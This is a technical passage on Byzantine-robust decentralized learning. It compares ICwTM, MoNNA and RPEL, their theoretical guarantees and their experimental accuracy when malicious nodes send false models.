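Any honest vector lies within a distance $D(x)$ of the honest average, so a constant above 1 is a weaker guarantee than picking one honest vector at random would give. The trimmed mean tolerates the most Byzantine nodes, but its guarantee is nearly meaningless when there are many of them, because trimming each coordinate separately only guarantees a smaller box around the honest vectors.

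### The objections to ICwTM

Fang and colleagues call the trimmed-mean version ICwTM and consider it effectively a variant of BRIDGE. They object that it at least doubles communication because nodes exchange gradients as well as models, that it requires all nodes to start from the same model, and that its analysis does not show how the network's shape affects learning.

Filtering both gradients and models takes more communication than the first objection suggests. With 20 nodes, 4 of them Byzantine, the formula in *Collaborative Learning as an Agreement Problem* requires 14 repetitions of the trimmed mean for the gradients and 5 for the models in round 1,000. The broadcast method adds further messages to each of these 19 repetitions. BRIDGE-T, by comparison, exchanges models once per round.

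A common starting model is easier to provide, since the nodes only need to share a seed before training. The third objection is correct because ICwTM assumes that every node can exchange messages with every other, so it doesn't apply to sparse networks. However, its theory covers heterogeneous data, for which BRIDGE-T has no convergence theorem.

### MoNNA: momentum in place of a gradient filter

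*Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents MoNNA, which also handles heterogeneous data and an asynchronous network in which all nodes can communicate, but its nodes exchange only models. The honest nodes again start from the same model. In each round, an honest node updates its momentum and moves its model in the opposite direction to get an intermediate model, as in ClippedGossip. It broadcasts this model and waits for $M - b - 1$ models from other nodes. It then drops the $b$ models farthest from its own and averages the remaining $M - 2b$, including its own.

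Farhadkhani and colleagues call this filter nearest-neighbour averaging. *Collaborative Learning as an Agreement Problem* had already mentioned a similar rule as a faster substitute for MDA, because a node that trusts its own vector does not have to search all possible groups.

To see how this replaces the gradient filter, suppose all honest nodes start a round with the same model. As with workers that take one step from a server's model, filtering the new models is then equivalent to filtering the momentum vectors, even though the node receives no gradients.

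In practice, the honest models are only approximately equal, so the proof has to control the differences between the models and between their momentum vectors. These differences reinforce each other. Different models produce different gradients, which make the momentum vectors differ, and applying those vectors moves the models farther apart. A small enough step size limits both differences.

The analysis uses two constants that resemble the conditions for averaging agreement. One exchange of models must multiply the mean squared distance of the honest models from their average by at most $\alpha < 1$. It may shift that average by a squared distance of at most $\lambda$ times the same quantity. Without momentum, the squared gradient that remains after long training is then of order

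$$\frac{\lambda\,(s^2 + \zeta^2)}{(1-\alpha)^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the noise in an honest gradient and $\zeta^2$ measures heterogeneity, as before. The attacker can hide a false model within the honest spread, and both noise and heterogeneity widen that spread.

Momentum removes the part due to noise, as it does at a server. The theorem again ties the momentum coefficient to the step size, here with $\beta = \sqrt{1 - 12\rho L}$, and uses smaller steps for longer runs. If $M \ge 11b$, every honest node then returns a model whose expected squared gradient is of order

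$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1+b}{MT}} + \frac{b}{M}\,\zeta^2$$

after $T$ rounds. The second term matches the order of the unavoidable error for heterogeneous data, even though no node has filtered a gradient. LEARN reduces noise in a more expensive way, by using larger and larger batches.

The theorem's constants become enormous as the share of Byzantine nodes nears the limit. With one Byzantine node among 11, the theorem allows the squared gradient to stay as high as about 33 million times $\zeta^2$. With one among 100, the factor is 134. In theory, MoNNA can also tolerate Byzantine nodes making up almost a fifth of the total, but this requires more gradient computations and several exchanges per round, and the number of exchanges grows with $\log M$.

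### Tests of MoNNA against its rivals

In experiments published in 2023, Farhadkhani and colleagues trained a classifier of small colour images on 16 nodes, 3 of them Byzantine. With one exchange per round, the theorem covers only one Byzantine node among 16. To imitate delays, they always delivered the false messages to the honest nodes first.

MoNNA came close to the accuracy of DGD without attackers under all four attacks, which included "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation. ClippedGossip did about as well when the attackers only changed labels, but lost much of its accuracy under the other attacks. Under two of them it fell to 10%, no better than guessing. BRIDGE and LEARN stayed at about 10% throughout. LEARN also computed 2,001,000 gradients per node, compared with 100,000 for each of the others, because its batch size grew by one in every round.

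These results show how much the earlier tests of BRIDGE depended on weak attackers that sent random vectors. They do not isolate the effect of nearest-neighbour averaging, because the algorithms also differed in their use of momentum. MoNNA used momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ and ClippedGossip with $\beta = 0.9$, while BRIDGE and LEARN used none. Some of MoNNA's advantage may come from momentum, which the other algorithms could also use.

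### Sampling peers at random

In MoNNA, every node sends its model to every other node, so 100,000 nodes send almost 10 billion messages per round. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) reduces this number with an algorithm called RPEL. RPEL keeps MoNNA's momentum and local step, but each node then requests models from only $k$ other nodes, which it picks at random each round, and filters these models together with its own.

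Nodes receive only the models they request, because Byzantine nodes could otherwise send false models to everyone in every round. Choosing nodes at random also keeps attackers from benefiting from their position, whereas in a fixed network they can surround one honest node. This design requires that any node can contact any other and that all nodes follow a common clock.

The filter needs an upper bound $\hat b$ on the number of Byzantine nodes in a sample, and the bound should hold for every honest node in every round. With 100 nodes, 10 of them Byzantine, and $k = 15$, a sample contains 1.5 Byzantine nodes on average. But the 90 honest nodes draw 18,000 samples over 200 rounds, and some will contain many more. The chance of eight or more Byzantine nodes is about 1.5 in a million for one sample, and the chance that this happens at least once in the whole run is about 2.6%. El Mrini and colleagues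 therefore set $\hat b = 7$. The filter then has to withstand 7 false models among 16, or 44%, although only 10% of the nodes are Byzantine.

For a fixed Byzantine share, the required sample size $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes and rounds, so the number of messages per round is of order $M \log M$ instead of $M^2$. In a simulation with 100,000 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine, samples of 30 peers gave every honest node an honest majority in all 200 rounds. The chance of at least one Byzantine majority during such a run is about 6% by direct calculation, and it falls to about one in 3,000 with samples of 40. The simulation only drew samples and did not train a model.

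### What the guarantee requires

If the bound $\hat b$ holds and the filter is accurate enough, the expected squared gradient at each honest node falls to order

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat b + 1}{(k+1)\,T}} + \frac{\hat b + 1}{k+1}\,\zeta^2.$$

The extra 1 in $\hat b + 1$ accounts for the difference between the average over a few sampled honest models and the average over all of them. The guarantee holds for all honest nodes simultaneously with a chosen probability $p$, and a higher $p$ requires larger samples.

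The proof of this theorem needs more than an honest majority in every sample: fewer than one eighth of the models in any sample may be false. This is because it requires the filter's coefficient $\kappa$, from the general condition for gradient filters, to be below 1/6, and no filter can have a coefficient smaller than $\hat b/(k + 1 - 2\hat b)$. If 10% of 100,000 nodes are Byzantine, keeping every sample below one eighth would take roughly several thousand peers per sample, not 30. The sample size still grows logarithmically, but it starts from a large number unless the Byzantine share is very small.

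The experiments tested conditions well outside those the theorem covers. The nodes filtered models with nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. They faced three attacks, in which the Byzantine nodes could send different models to different nodes.

| Task | Nodes | Byzantine | Peers sampled | Largest share of false models assumed | Messages per round, compared with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
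| Handwritten digits | 100 | 10 | 15 | 44% | 1,500 instead of 9,900 |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 6 | 15 | 38% | 450 instead of 870 |
| Small colour images | 20 | 3 | 6 | 43% | 120 instead of 380 |

El Mrini and colleagues report very high accuracy on the digits under all three attacks. On the colour images, accuracy was nearly 75%, about the same as when each node received models from all 19 others. They also compared RPEL with methods for fixed networks, using random networks with the same number of links. RPEL was more robust, especially when each node had few links, and its least accurate honest node was consistently more accurate than the least accurate honest node under the other methods.
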